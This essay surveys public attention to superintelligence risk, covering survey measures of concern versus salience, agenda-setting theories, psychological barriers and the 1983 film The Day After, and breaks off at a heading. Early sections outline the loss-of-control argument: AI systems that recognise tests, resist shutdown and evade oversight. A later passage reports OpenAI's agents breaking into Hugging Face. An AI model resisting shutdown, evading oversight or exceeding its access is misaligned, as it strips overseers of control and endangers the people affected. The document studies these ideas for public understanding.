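# Public attention to superintelligence risk and the role of concrete stories in communicating it

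## What superintelligence is, and what it means for the public to attend to it

Superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system, or group of AI systems, that outperforms the best humans at almost every intellectual task. Some researchers think that people could lose control of such a system, with consequences as severe as human extinction. For decades, only a small group of philosophers, computer scientists and, later, employees of AI companies worried about this. They tried to reach a wider audience with books, open letters and fictional histories of the near future, and in the summer and autumn of 2026 the audience grew sharply. It is hard to judge whether the stories had much to do with that growth, partly because "attention" can mean several things.

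### Superintelligence and loss of control

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave superintelligence its usual modern definition in 2014: an intellect that far exceeds human cognitive performance in "virtually all domains of interest". He left open how anyone would build such an intellect and whether it would be conscious. The definition excludes the chess computer Deep Blue and Google's AlphaZero, which plays Go, chess and shogi. As *AI as IA* (2025) explains, both are superhuman only within a narrow domain and useless outside it.

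Researchers disagree about how capable a system must be to count as superintelligent. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, reserves "artificial general intelligence" for a system at roughly the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. It defines superintelligence as a system that can outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology, and do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. A system that outperformed every individual expert would be superintelligent under the simpler definition but might not meet this one.

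On September 22, 2026, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that US government documents would from then on use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to The Express Tribune's *Trump says US will henceforth call AI 'super intelligence'* (2026). Under that usage, an ordinary chatbot is a superintelligence, so it may be unclear which meaning respondents to later polls about "superintelligence" had in mind.

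Loss of control means that AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer correct or stop them. The argument that this could happen starts with leading AI companies' aim of automating AI research. If they succeed, AI systems will help to build better AI systems, which will do research faster still, and capability could rise from about the human level to far above it in a short time. No one can yet reliably make such systems pursue the goals their developers intend, and good behaviour in tests is weak evidence that a system has those goals if it can recognise a test. A system with some other goal would be more likely to achieve it if it avoided shutdown, since it could do nothing once switched off. If it also surpassed people at planning, persuasion and breaking into computers, people might be unable to stop it.

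The companies state the first premise themselves. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*). It said the system carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have a full automated researcher by March 2028. By November, forecasters were telling Croxton (2026, *‘I was seriously wrong’*) that superintelligence might arrive as early as 2027 because AI was already speeding up research.

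The second premise, rapid self-improvement, is older and less certain. The mathematician I. J. Good proposed in 1965 that sufficiently capable machines could help to design more capable successors. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns against reading too much into AI's growing share of research work, because a self-improvement loop exists only if the improvements from one cycle add to the capacity for the next. Genewein and colleagues write that such a loop could in theory produce faster-than-exponential growth, in which the growth rate itself keeps rising. But frictions in finite systems usually slow such growth into an S-shaped curve, they add, and nobody knows where those frictions will begin for AI research. They also think that even a superintelligence would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent.

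Experts disagree about the conclusion. More than 100 of them contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) present as a synthesis of the scientific evidence. The report is the latest in a series that governments commissioned after the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. It treats loss of control as possible if systems learn to evade oversight, carry out long-term plans and resist attempts to shut them down. Views on how likely that is "vary widely", according to Inside Privacy's summary, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

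Those who reject the argument mostly dispute its picture of AI. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They see it as a tool that people can keep control of without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan (2025) objects on political grounds that the story of an inevitable, godlike machine flatters the technologists who tell it, since it casts them as the only people able to keep humanity safe.

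### Awareness, concern, salience and mobilisation

Awareness means having heard of a risk, even if a person knows little more than its name. Concern is the worry people report when a survey asks about a risk. Salience is how high an issue ranks among the problems people consider important, especially when no one prompts them. Mobilisation is action people take because of an issue, such as voting, contacting a representative, donating or protesting.

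News reports often treat attention and concern as the same thing, but pollsters measure them in quite different ways. To measure concern, they name the risk and ask people about it. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed a nationally representative US survey from 2023 that asked people how risky they thought advanced AI was and whether they favoured slowing or banning it. It found broad support for regulation, and people who saw more risk were more likely to support both mild and strict measures. Because every question raised the subject of AI, the answers cannot show how often people thought about it before the survey.

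Pollsters measure salience by letting respondents name the issue themselves. The traditional wording in the United States is "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" Since 2023, 10,492 people have answered a close variant in their own words for a Washington University survey. *Americans' Top Concerns Reflect Both Common Ground and Partisan Splits*, the university's report on the results, found that the economy and inflation came first across party lines.

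Denise, an invented survey respondent, manages a pharmacy in Ohio. The interviewer starts with the open question, and she answers "the price of everything". Asked for a second problem, she mentions the cost of her mother's care. Ten minutes later, the interviewer asks whether she has heard that AI might become more capable than people and escape their control. She says she heard something about it on the news, is very worried, and definitely wants the government to slow it down. She has not written to anyone about it, given money or changed her vote. Her answers fit both a headline about worried Americans and a chart that puts inflation at the top and leaves AI out. A poll of a thousand people just like her would accurately put concern at 100 percent and salience at zero.

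Denise's answers are consistent. She can say she is "very worried" about AI without worrying less about anything else, whereas the open question requires her to weigh AI against her grocery bill. Good Authority, a site where political scientists write for general readers, likewise says that issue importance is relative because people have limited time and mental bandwidth. The order of the questions matters too. If the interviewer had asked about AI first, Denise might well have named it in answer to the open question.

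Surveys about climate change show the same gap. Yeager, Larson and colleagues (2011) noted in *Measuring Americans' Issue Priorities* that few Americans ever named global warming or the environment in reply to the traditional question. When the researchers asked a new version of the question, the answers showed more concern, so a low score on the traditional question is poor evidence of indifference.

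Another defect of the measure is that it favors current problems over possible future ones, such as a catastrophe caused by superintelligence. Jennings and Wlezien (2011), in *Distinguishing between most important problems and issues?*, found that answers about the most important "problem" and the most important "issue" were strikingly similar, and that both mostly tracked what people thought was going wrong at the time. They concluded that a good measure of importance did not yet exist. In answer to any question of this kind, people are less likely to name a catastrophe that has not happened, even if they think it matters enormously. For a future danger, changes in the share of people who name it are probably more informative than the share itself.

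People who consider an issue important do not necessarily act on it either. Political scientists who studied US elections from 1980 to 2008 found little consistent evidence that people vote on the issues they call important to them. Polls from 2026 that report worry about AI, or even a rise in its ranking among issues, do not show what worried people will do.

### How an issue reaches the policy agenda

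The policy agenda is the short list of issues that officials are working on at a given time. Most public worries never reach it. Political scientists have two long-standing explanations of why some do, one centred on government and the other on the public's attention span.

John Kingdon set out the first in 1984. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) traces his model to the "garbage can" theory of 1972, in which problems and solutions move through an organisation independently and meet almost by accident. Kingdon described three streams. In the problem stream, officials come to see a condition as a problem, often after a major event. In the policy stream, specialists work up proposals, whether or not anyone has asked for them. The politics stream includes the national mood and changes of government. When the three come together, a "policy window" opens, usually briefly.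 Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) stress that proposals have to exist before the attention arrives, since attention often shifts to another problem before anyone can draft one from scratch. They add that most windows close before anyone has used them.

In this model, a frightening story about AI mainly affects the problem stream. It can convince officials that a danger exists and still change nothing if there is no workable proposal or no willing government. The UN meeting of September 2026 is a fair example. Secretary-General António Guterres called on the leading AI powers to open a dialogue like the Cold War one between the United States and the Soviet Union. At the same meeting, Trump dismissed international supervision of AI as a "globalist scheme", The Express Tribune reported. Attention was high and there was a proposal, but political support was missing in the United States, the country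 that mattered most.

The second account comes from the economist Anthony Downs. In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), he argued that Americans rarely keep their attention on one domestic issue for long, even when the problem is serious and unsolved. He called this pattern the issue-attention cycle and divided it into five stages. In the first, specialists worry about a bad condition that the public has not noticed. A dramatic event then alarms the public and makes people enthusiastic about fixing the problem quickly. Next, people realise what a solution would cost. In the fourth stage, interest gradually declines. In the last, the issue receives little attention for a long time, with occasional revivals.

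Downs's cycle describes salience much better than concern. *Environment an Enduring Concern*, a review in Resources of a decade of polls on Downs's own example, found that pollution had largely vanished from open-ended lists of the biggest problems while support for environmental protection held up. A short burst of attention also need not be wasted. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) found that government organisations were most active on an issue during the peak of public concern or immediately after it. If that holds for AI, the months around a peak are the ones to examine for lasting effects.

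Public attention to AI safety seems to have peaked more than once already. Sinha (2026) writes in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* that the topic has taken over public debate at least once a year since 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments. These surges could be the cycle repeating or a rising trend with lulls in it, and we cannot tell which from their number alone.

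### Ways of communicating the risk

People who want the public to take superintelligence seriously have used several forms of communication. The *AI Risk Concrete Stories* page on the online forum LessWrong groups some of them together as narratives of possible catastrophes that make an abstract risk more tangible. That category is broad, and the forms below give an audience different reasons for belief.

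| Form | What the audience receives | Example | Where doubt enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract argument | Premises and a conclusion, without characters or dates | Good's 1965 case for self-improving machines | Any premise may be false, and the whole is hard to picture |
| Parable | An invented tale that illustrates a general point and makes no forecast | The stories in the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | The real case may not resemble the tale |
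| Dated scenario | One possible future, as a sequence of events with dates | *AI 2027*, from 2025 | Each added detail lowers the probability of the whole |
| Film | Acted scenes, which a mass audience may watch at the same time | *The Day After*, a 1983 drama about nuclear war | Viewers may treat it as entertainment |
| Account of a real incident | Events that took place, usually with limited harm | The 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, by OpenAI's agents | The step from the incident to a catastrophe is an inference |
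| Insider's statement | The judgement of someone with inside knowledge | The AI researcher Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in 2026 | The audience has to trust the speaker |

In practice the forms mix. A book can place parables inside an argument, and most people learn of a real incident through a story that someone else has already shaped. Sinha, who is sceptical of the whole vocabulary of superintelligence, objects to how journalists and security firms shaped the story of the Hugging Face breach by writing of "rogue" agents and breakouts. Yet Sinha names that breach and Coxon's resignation as the triggers for the surge in attention in September 2026. Both were real events, which suggests that invented stories were not the immediate cause. But this is one commentator's reading, and earlier stories may have prepared people to see the breach as a warning.

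## Why few people thought about superintelligence

Before 2026, few people worked on the risks from superintelligence, and most of the public seems to have thought about them only when a pollster asked. One possible reason is that people never gave the subject their attention, because people are bad at thinking about remote dangers or because studying them brings an individual little benefit. Another is that many people heard the argument for loss of control and thought it was wrong. The difference matters to campaigners because a vivid story may persuade someone who has never considered the danger, but it gives an informed sceptic no new reason to believe the danger is real.

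### The size of the field and the public's ranking of AI

McAleese (2025), in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, estimated that the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time staff worked on AI safety that year, up from 400 in 2022. About 600 did technical research, and 500 worked in areas such as policy and advocacy. He counted staff at known organisations, so the totals omit people who study the subject on the side. They also include many who work on the faults of present systems, so presumably fewer worked on superintelligence in particular. The careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours gives a higher figure of "a few thousand people" in *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, but this covers work on the most important challenges from AI in general, including the danger that a small group uses AI to seize power.

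Few people work full time on most of the things the public worries about, so a small field is weak evidence of public indifference. Surveys are better evidence. Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025) reports a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. Seismic is a nonprofit that tries to raise public concern about AI, so it had no obvious motive to understate that concern. Even so, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that respondents ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment. The same researchers report that around 60 percent of people in various polls, including Seismic's, were concerned about loss of control.

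Those answers resemble the ones from Denise, the invented pharmacy manager who was very worried about AI once an interviewer mentioned it. They do not explain why so many people who called themselves concerned ranked AI low, or why the other 40 percent or so were not concerned.

The low ranking may not have lasted. In June 2026, GZERO Media (2026) reported a poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries in which just over a third placed AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security. The pollsters asked a different question in a different set of countries, so the two surveys cannot be used to measure how far AI rose. But if it rose at all within a year, fixed features of human psychology cannot fully explain the earlier low ranking.

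### Psychological barriers

Trippenbach and colleagues argue that psychological mechanisms explain the public's weak response to warnings of extinction. They acknowledge that they lack direct experimental evidence that some of these mechanisms, including the tendency to avoid thinking about death, apply to AI. Most of the support comes from research on other subjects.

People often judge how likely an event is by how easily they can think of an example, a shortcut that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named the availability heuristic in 1973. No one can remember a catastrophe caused by superintelligence, so the heuristic should make one seem improbable, whatever its real probability.

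Google searches fit this account fairly well. Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the open letters and the Bletchley Park summit of 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported on suicides that followed long conversations with chatbots. These cases seem to have drawn public attention that expert warnings had not. However, they involved the deaths of minors, which would have drawn attention under almost any theory, and search data are volatile.

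People tend to underestimate exponential growth because they extend the trend in a straight line. Suppose the longest task an AI system can complete doubles every year, from one hour at the start to 16 hours after four years. Someone who expects it to keep growing by eight hours a year, as it did in the fourth year, will predict 64 hours after ten years, but doubling gives 1,024. Experiments since the 1970s have found this error even among highly educated people who know about it. Trippenbach and colleagues think this error made accounts of rapid self-improvement, such as *AI 2027*, feel unrealistic and easy to dismiss.

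This bias can explain why people expected superintelligence late, but it is less able to explain why they did not worry about it. In a 2023 US survey by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, 67 percent of adults thought it at least moderately likely that AI would become more intelligent than people. In the same survey, 72 percent worried little or not at all about AI risks, according to Wilson, who advocates public outreach on the subject. Most people already accepted the end point of the curve. (The 72 percent is hard to square with the 60 percent who voiced concern about loss of control. Wording is probably part of the reason, since a person can call a danger concerning and still seldom worry about it.)

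Terror management theory, which psychologists developed in the 1980s, holds that reminders of death cause anxiety and that people defend themselves by clinging to their self-esteem and existing worldview. If so, a message like "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" might catch people's attention but then lead them to dismiss it.

The evidence for the theory has weakened. In one well-known experiment, American students wrote either about their own death or about watching television, and then judged two essays, one favourable to the United States and one critical. Those who had written about death preferred the favourable author more strongly. A project called Many Labs 4 repeated the experiment in 21 laboratories with about 2,200 participants and in 2022 reported practically no effect. Advice from the original researchers to some of the laboratories made no difference. Defenders of the theory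 dispute how the project selected and analysed its data. But even if they are right, the theory fits the five-country survey badly, because war brings death to mind at least as readily as AI does, and respondents ranked it higher.

Superintelligence had no link to most people's personal experience. People remember information better when they relate it to themselves, a finding known as the self-reference effect. Many people have lost a job or worried about a child, but hardly anyone has dealt with a machine that resisted being switched off.

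The self-reference effect is a finding about memory, though, and people do not seem to need a personal stake to worry about AI. In *What's scaring people about AI?*, Travis M. reports that 55 percent of participants in one study were highly concerned about its effects on society, while only 2.4 percent were more worried for themselves than for society. In the five-country survey, harms closer to people's own lives drew about as much concern as loss of control, with 57 percent concerned about mass unemployment and 60 percent about AI replacing human relationships. A personal link may matter more in moving people from concern to action, which would fit Seismic's later finding that messages about jobs and children motivated people more than messages about extinction.

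The public's only vivid examples of machines turning on people came from science fiction. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that films such as *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* let audiences picture loss of control but made it seem as unreal as superhero villains. Wilson found that friends and family tended to treat the risk as far-fetched science fiction.

This explanation is in tension with the one based on availability. If easily recalled examples make an event seem likely, decades of stories about killer robots should have made people more worried, and perhaps they did. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) cites a British study of eight common stories about AI, half of them optimistic, which found that the stories often evoked anxiety. So fiction may have spread a vague fear of AI while making it embarrassing to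 voice that fear in earnest. The embarrassment would matter most to scientists and officials, whose reputations depend on seeming serious.

### Waiting for other people to react

Embarrassment is central to the best-known explanation from within the field. It starts from an experiment in *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Latane and Darley, 1968), in which students filled in a questionnaire while smoke began to enter the room. Of the students who sat alone, 75 percent reported the smoke, compared with 10 percent of those who sat with two actors who ignored it. In five of eight groups of three real participants, nobody reported the smoke, even when it was thick enough to make them cough.

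*There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) applied the result to AI. Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn about superintelligence, thinks each student tried to look calm while checking the others, so they all saw calm people and took this as a sign of safety. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, but it gets people to leave because each person knows that all the others have heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving.

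Yudkowsky argued that no AI achievement would serve as an alarm, because people can explain away anything short of human-level AI. For example, when Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, observers learned partly that AI had advanced and partly that chess was easier for machines than they had supposed. He also described a conference panel at which most of the eminent researchers agreed that human-level AI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive feat they were very confident AI could not achieve within two years. After a silence, two of them offered tentative answers. Yudkowsky concluded that their earlier confidence came from a wish to sound sensible and not from any forecast, though a single exchange at a conference is weak evidence for that.

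Grace (2021), who also studies AI risk, doubts that even real fire alarms work this way. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people surrounded by calm actors stayed in their seats even though an alarm was also ringing. She also mentions a 1979 fire at a Woolworths store that killed ten people in its restaurant, where diners had reportedly been reluctant to leave their meals. She thinks groups usually accept a danger gradually, as evidence builds up and a few people risk embarrassment by speaking early. Fear of looking foolish slows this process but doesn't stop it. If she is right, the public could have acted without a decisive signal, and individuals who spoke out could make it easier for others to follow.

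People also hold back when they cannot see how others are reacting. In a companion study, *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Darley and Latané (1968) let participants overhear what sounded like an epileptic seizure. Participants who believed that one or four unseen people could also hear it were slower to report it than those who believed they alone could. The researchers attributed the delay to a weaker sense of personal responsibility. A citizen who has heard of superintelligence may similarly assume that governments or scientists are handling the risk.

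The smoke experiment probably applies more to AI researchers than to the public. Everyone in that room could see the smoke, but most citizens had never looked closely at the evidence on AI. Survey respondents also had no audience to embarrass them, so if they had secretly thought AI was among the most urgent problems, they could have said so. In June 2025, most did not. Hesitant experts may still have contributed to the low ranking, because the public heard fewer warnings.

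### The low payoff to studying a remote issue

Anthony Downs, the economist behind the issue-attention cycle, argued in 1957 that it is often rational for citizens to stay ignorant about politics. Learning takes time, and one person's vote or letter almost never changes the outcome. A self-interested citizen will make the effort only if *p* × *B* is greater than *c*, where *p* is the chance that her effort changes policy, *B* is what the better policy is worth to her, and *c* is the value of the time and money she would spend.

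Suppose Denise could read about AI for 20 hours and then lobby her representative, with a one in ten million chance of changing national policy. If a safer policy were worth a million dollars to her, her expected gain would be ten cents. But if she also cares about other people, she would count their gains too. A policy worth only $1,000 to each of 300 million Americans is worth $300 billion in total, so her chance of securing it is worth $30,000. The argument against making the effort therefore applies mainly to people who consider only themselves, or who doubt that their effort has any chance of working.

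Surveys on AI and jobs show the ignorance and inaction that Downs would expect. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Although correct answers to factual questions earned a reward, only about 24 percent chose prediction from three descriptions of how language models work, fewer than random guessing would produce. Among people who had read no political message, 64 percent wanted politicians to intervene on automation and AI. Across the whole sample, almost 43 percent said they intended to sign a petition, but only around 3 percent then signed it on Change.org. The survey had no questions about superintelligence, where the benefit to any one signer is even harder to see.

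Politicians gave voters little reason to look into superintelligence. Battiston and colleagues found that AI was not prominent in party platforms or parties' social media posts in Europe or the United States. One possible reason, suggested by their experiment, is that a party would gain few activists by taking up the issue. Political statements about AI moved people's policy preferences in the expected direction, but optimistic or balanced ones cut willingness to sign a petition by about three percentage points.

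Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed about 500 local elected officials in both 2022 and 2023. Fifty-two percent felt inadequately informed to make decisions about AI, and 57 percent thought they were unlikely to have to make any in the next few years.

The small benefit of learning about superintelligence cannot be the full explanation. One citizen can do about as little to stop global warming as to stop a superintelligence, yet climate change ranked above AI in the five-country survey. The difference is probably that climate change takes less effort to learn about. After decades of news coverage and party conflict, people absorb the basics without trying, while in 2025 they still had to seek out the arguments about superintelligence.

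### People who heard the argument and found it weak

All of these explanations depend on the assumption that people would have worried if they had paid attention. Wilson states this assumption openly. Many conversations gave him the impression that people are sceptical about AI risk because they don't understand it, rather than because they disagree. To test whether explanation helps, he had 100 Americans each read one of four short texts about the danger, which took about three minutes on average. Afterwards, 79 percent said they were more concerned.

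That result is much weaker than it looks. Wilson had no control group, and 20 of the readers were friends or relatives. He also used a leading question, asking whether the text had changed their level of concern. None of the readers saw a sceptic's reply, so the pilot cannot show whether their concern would last after reading one.

One serious reply is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), in which Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI may become far more capable but deny that capability automatically turns into power. They argue that organisations adopt new technology slowly where mistakes could do serious harm, and usually won't let a system make important decisions until it has proved reliable in less important ones. Developers can also limit what a system may access, monitor it and build in fail-safes, as engineers do with other dangerous machinery. These measures are meant to work even if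 the system has the wrong goals. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI will greatly outperform trained people at forecasting world events, where much of the uncertainty is irreducible, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

Someone who agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor can expect AI to become smarter than people and still not worry much about losing control of it. Rethink Priorities found this combination of views in a 2023 survey. Wilson reads it as a failure to grasp the implications, but the result would also fit respondents who share Narayanan and Kapoor's view. The weakest point in Narayanan and Kapoor's case is probably its reliance on institutions to be careful. If companies give poorly understood systems wide access because their competitors do, safeguards may be missing when people need them.

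The strongest evidence of informed disagreement comes from a tournament on threats to humanity that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. It included 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions about world events. The organisers paid participants for accuracy and persuasive explanations and had them debate in teams for months, but few changed their minds. At the end, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 percent, while the median AI expert put it at 3 percent.

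The institute followed this up in 2023 with a study of 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. Each participant spent between 25 and 100 hours on it over eight weeks. The median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 percent in the worried group and stayed near 0.1 percent among the sceptics. Both groups could summarise the other side's arguments well, so misunderstanding is a poor explanation of the gap. The researchers found that much of it came from differences in general outlook. The sceptics expected change to be slower and wanted strong evidence before accepting an extraordinary claim, while the worried group thought that creating a more intelligent rival was dangerous on its face.

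Informed sceptics can still be wrong. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave an average probability of about 2 percent to AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it about 9 percent. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups had underestimated the pace of progress despite careful study. The sceptics may still be right that people will keep control of AI, even if they were wrong about its speed.

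Outside the tournament, studies have linked knowledge of AI to both more and less worry about it. Brauner and colleagues compared how 119 academic AI experts and 1,110 members of the public rated scenarios drawn from a list of 71, including "AI considers humans as a threat". The experts thought the scenarios more likely to come true but saw less risk and more benefit in them. They may have had better information, or been inclined to think well of their own field. The same paper cites a 2024 study in which people who knew more about ChatGPT tended to see AI as riskier.

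### How to tell inattention from disagreement

Disagreement is a natural explanation for the people who told pollsters they were not concerned. It explains less well why others said they were concerned and still ranked AI low, although some of them may have thought the danger serious but improbable. Inattention is a simpler explanation for their answers. Because each explanation may be true of different people, a useful test has to show which one applies to each person, not just compare averages.

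| Test | Result that would point to inattention | Result that would point to disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Give a random half of a sample the argument and its best rebuttal, give the rest an unrelated text, and ask everyone about AI a month later | Concern rises a good deal and stays up | Concern hardly moves |
| Ask people to restate the argument in their own words | Few unworried people can do it | Many unworried people can, and they name the premise they reject |
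| Survey the same people before and after a widely reported incident | Almost any prominent story about AI raises its ranking | Opinions move mainly when the incident contradicts a sceptic's stated reason |

The 2023 project comes close to the second test, but its sceptics were a small, highly selected group who knew far more about forecasting than the average voter. Wilson's pilot would have come closer to the first test if it had included a control group, a rebuttal and a later follow-up.

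The third test can be applied to the events of 2026. A person who trusted companies to contain their systems would have a specific reason to reconsider after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. If she had never thought about superintelligence, an insider's resignation or a popular film might have prompted her to think about it just as well.

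## The Day After: a 1983 film about nuclear war and what it changed

A popular film can make people aware of a danger they have never thought about. The best-studied example is probably *The Day After*, a television drama about nuclear war that the American network ABC broadcast on November 20, 1983. Several research teams questioned people before and after the broadcast. Viewers were more anxious afterwards, and people thought about nuclear war more for a few weeks, but their views on what the government should do hardly changed. The film is also often credited with turning President Ronald Reagan towards arms control, though the evidence for that is weak.

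### The film and the fight over it

The story takes place in and around Kansas City and the university town of Lawrence, Kansas, a region with many missile silos. It begins with ordinary people, including a surgeon and a farming family preparing for a wedding, while a crisis builds in Germany. Then American missiles launch from the silos, and Soviet missiles hit minutes later. Survivors lose their hair, and farmers scoff at official advice to scrape the contaminated topsoil off their fields. At the end, the dying surgeon weeps in the ruins of his house.

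About 100 million people watched *The Day After*, according to Overpeck's history of the film's reception, *Remember! it's Only a Movie!* (2012). In *Before and after the day after* (1986), Crossen, Smith and colleagues put the audience at over 80 million. ABC 17 News reports that 46 percent of American homes tuned in.

The nuclear freeze movement, which wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to stop adding to their arsenals, treated the film as free publicity. "ABC is doing a $7 million advertising job for our issue," one campaigner told the *New York Times*. Overpeck describes how freeze groups got advance copies, sent out kits for local events and organised viewing parties. Members of one group, Physicians for Social Responsibility, appeared on more than 150 television and 100 radio programmes around the time of the broadcast. Conservatives attacked the film as propaganda, which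 gave it more publicity.

The White House also prepared for the broadcast. Kevin Hopkins, who directed its Office of Policy Information, saw the film on November 2 and sent a memo to Reagan's adviser Edwin Meese the next day. Hopkins (1983) advised against attacking the film or quibbling over its details. He suggested that Reagan give a five-minute televised address just before the film and enclosed a draft. In it, Reagan would argue that a nuclear freeze would still leave thousands of warheads aimed at American cities, so the United States should keep a strong deterrent and negotiate real reductions.

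Two days before the broadcast, Reagan (1983), in his *Diary Entry* for November 18, called the film "anti-nuke" propaganda and said the administration would "take it over". Immediately after the film, Secretary of State George Shultz gave viewers the administration's interpretation in an interview on ABC. He agreed that nuclear war was unacceptable and said that this had been the basis of American policy for decades.

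Many people had expected the film to cause panic. The Federal Emergency Management Agency added staff, and local groups set up hotlines for distressed viewers, but the hotlines stayed mostly quiet. Researchers telephoned parents the night after the broadcast and found that the film had not upset children much overall (*Emotional Responses to a Televised Nuclear Holocaust Film*, 1986).

### How much people thought about nuclear war

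The psychologist Susan Fiske reviewed the research in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (1986) and concluded that the film's clearest effect was that people spent more time thinking about nuclear war. The political scientists Stanley Feldman and Lee Sigelman (1985) found this especially among less-educated viewers. They also found that people thought about the subject more if they had read newspaper articles about it or discussed it with others. The effect faded after several weeks.

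In *Fallout From The Day After*, Schofield and Pavelchak (1989) surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and questioned the same people again afterwards. Many of the changes they found, including the rise in attention, appeared among viewers and non-viewers alike. They took this as a sign that the surrounding controversy had contributed to the film's impact. That inference is reasonable, but without a group untouched by the publicity, the survey cannot separate the film's effects from those of other news that month.

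One small study suggests that the film affected the salience of nuclear war more than its rank among the country's problems. Fiske and other psychologists use "salience" for how much an issue is on people's minds. In *Dramatic Television and Agenda Setting*, Miller and Quarles (1984) interviewed 92 adults in Knoxville, Tennessee, before the broadcast and 232 after it. Watching the film made people more likely to name nuclear issues as a primary concern. But when asked to compare nuclear war with inflation, unemployment, crime and American military involvement abroad, viewers gave it no more importance than non-viewers did.

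### Beliefs and feelings

The film made people's expectations of nuclear war bleaker. Fiske cites two studies, one by Feldman and Sigelman, in which people became more pessimistic about shelters, medical care, food supplies and their own chances of survival. For *Attitudes about Arms Control and Effects of "The Day After"*, Nelson and Slem (1984) gave 370 university students a questionnaire eight days before the film and again ten days after it, without telling them why. Only those who had watched became significantly more anxious about nuclear war and more convinced of its harmful effects, so the change in this study seems to have come from the film itself.

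The immediate distress may have passed quickly. In *War of the Worlds Revisited*, Daniel, Wolff and Smith (1987) measured the mood of 37 people just before and just after they watched the film. Their average score on an anxiety scale from 20 to 80 rose from about 41 to 55. Among the 19 who repeated the questionnaire three days later, scores had returned to roughly their starting level. The sample was small and included 13 people who were already active on nuclear war, and the 18 who dropped out may have felt differently. The researchers also compared their results with an older experiment in which students watched a film about woodworking accidents. Among men, *The Day After* raised anxiety by 11 points and the woodworking film by 14.

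Studies disagree about whether the film also changed how likely people thought nuclear war was and how able they felt to do anything about it. Schofield and Pavelchak found that people changed their estimates of the likelihood and felt less able to act. Fiske's review found essentially no effect on either belief. *Before and After "The Day After"* (Adams, 1984) reported a national telephone survey that found no change in how likely or how severe people thought a nuclear war would be.

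Timing may explain part of the conflict. Adams and his co-workers interviewed 510 people earlier on the evening of the broadcast and 418 after it ended. The first group had already seen weeks of publicity. If the controversy produced much of the film's effect, as Schofield and Pavelchak believed, a survey that began that evening would miss most of what the controversy had changed.

### Policy attitudes

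None of the more than a dozen studies Fiske lists found that the film affected what people wanted done about nuclear weapons. The studies used national, local and classroom samples, with follow-ups that ranged from minutes to months. In Adams's survey, support for a mutual freeze stayed the same. The only significant change favoured Reagan. When asked whether he or Walter Mondale, a Democratic presidential candidate, was more likely to preside over a nuclear war, 47 percent of respondents declined to pick either man before the film and 58 percent after it. In a later account of the survey, Crossen and colleagues called this a "rally-round-the-flag" effect. Shultz's interview may have contributed to it, but the survey could not show that.

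Opinion moved little partly because about 77 percent of Americans already supported a mutual freeze, so the film had few people left to convert. Support for more defence spending had also fallen by half between 1980 and 1982, before the film aired. NORC, the research organisation that runs the General Social Survey, described this as the largest shift on any question in the survey's history to that point. Someone who compared opinion in 1980 and 1984 might easily credit the film with this earlier change.

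Another reason, according to Nelson and Slem, is that attitudes to arms control depended on beliefs about Soviet intentions and the value of nuclear superiority, which the film did not address. For example, a television news programme followed two families, and both thought the film argued against deterrence. The family that supported a freeze called the film a slap in the face to the complacent, while the other called it psychological warfare against the American people.

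A film with the opposite politics did no better at changing opinion. In 1987 ABC broadcast *Amerika*, a drama about life in the United States under Soviet control. Before the broadcast, 15 percent of Adams's sample thought the country spent too little on its military. EPPC (1987), a conservative think tank, reported that the figure afterwards was also 15 percent among those who watched.

### Intended and actual action

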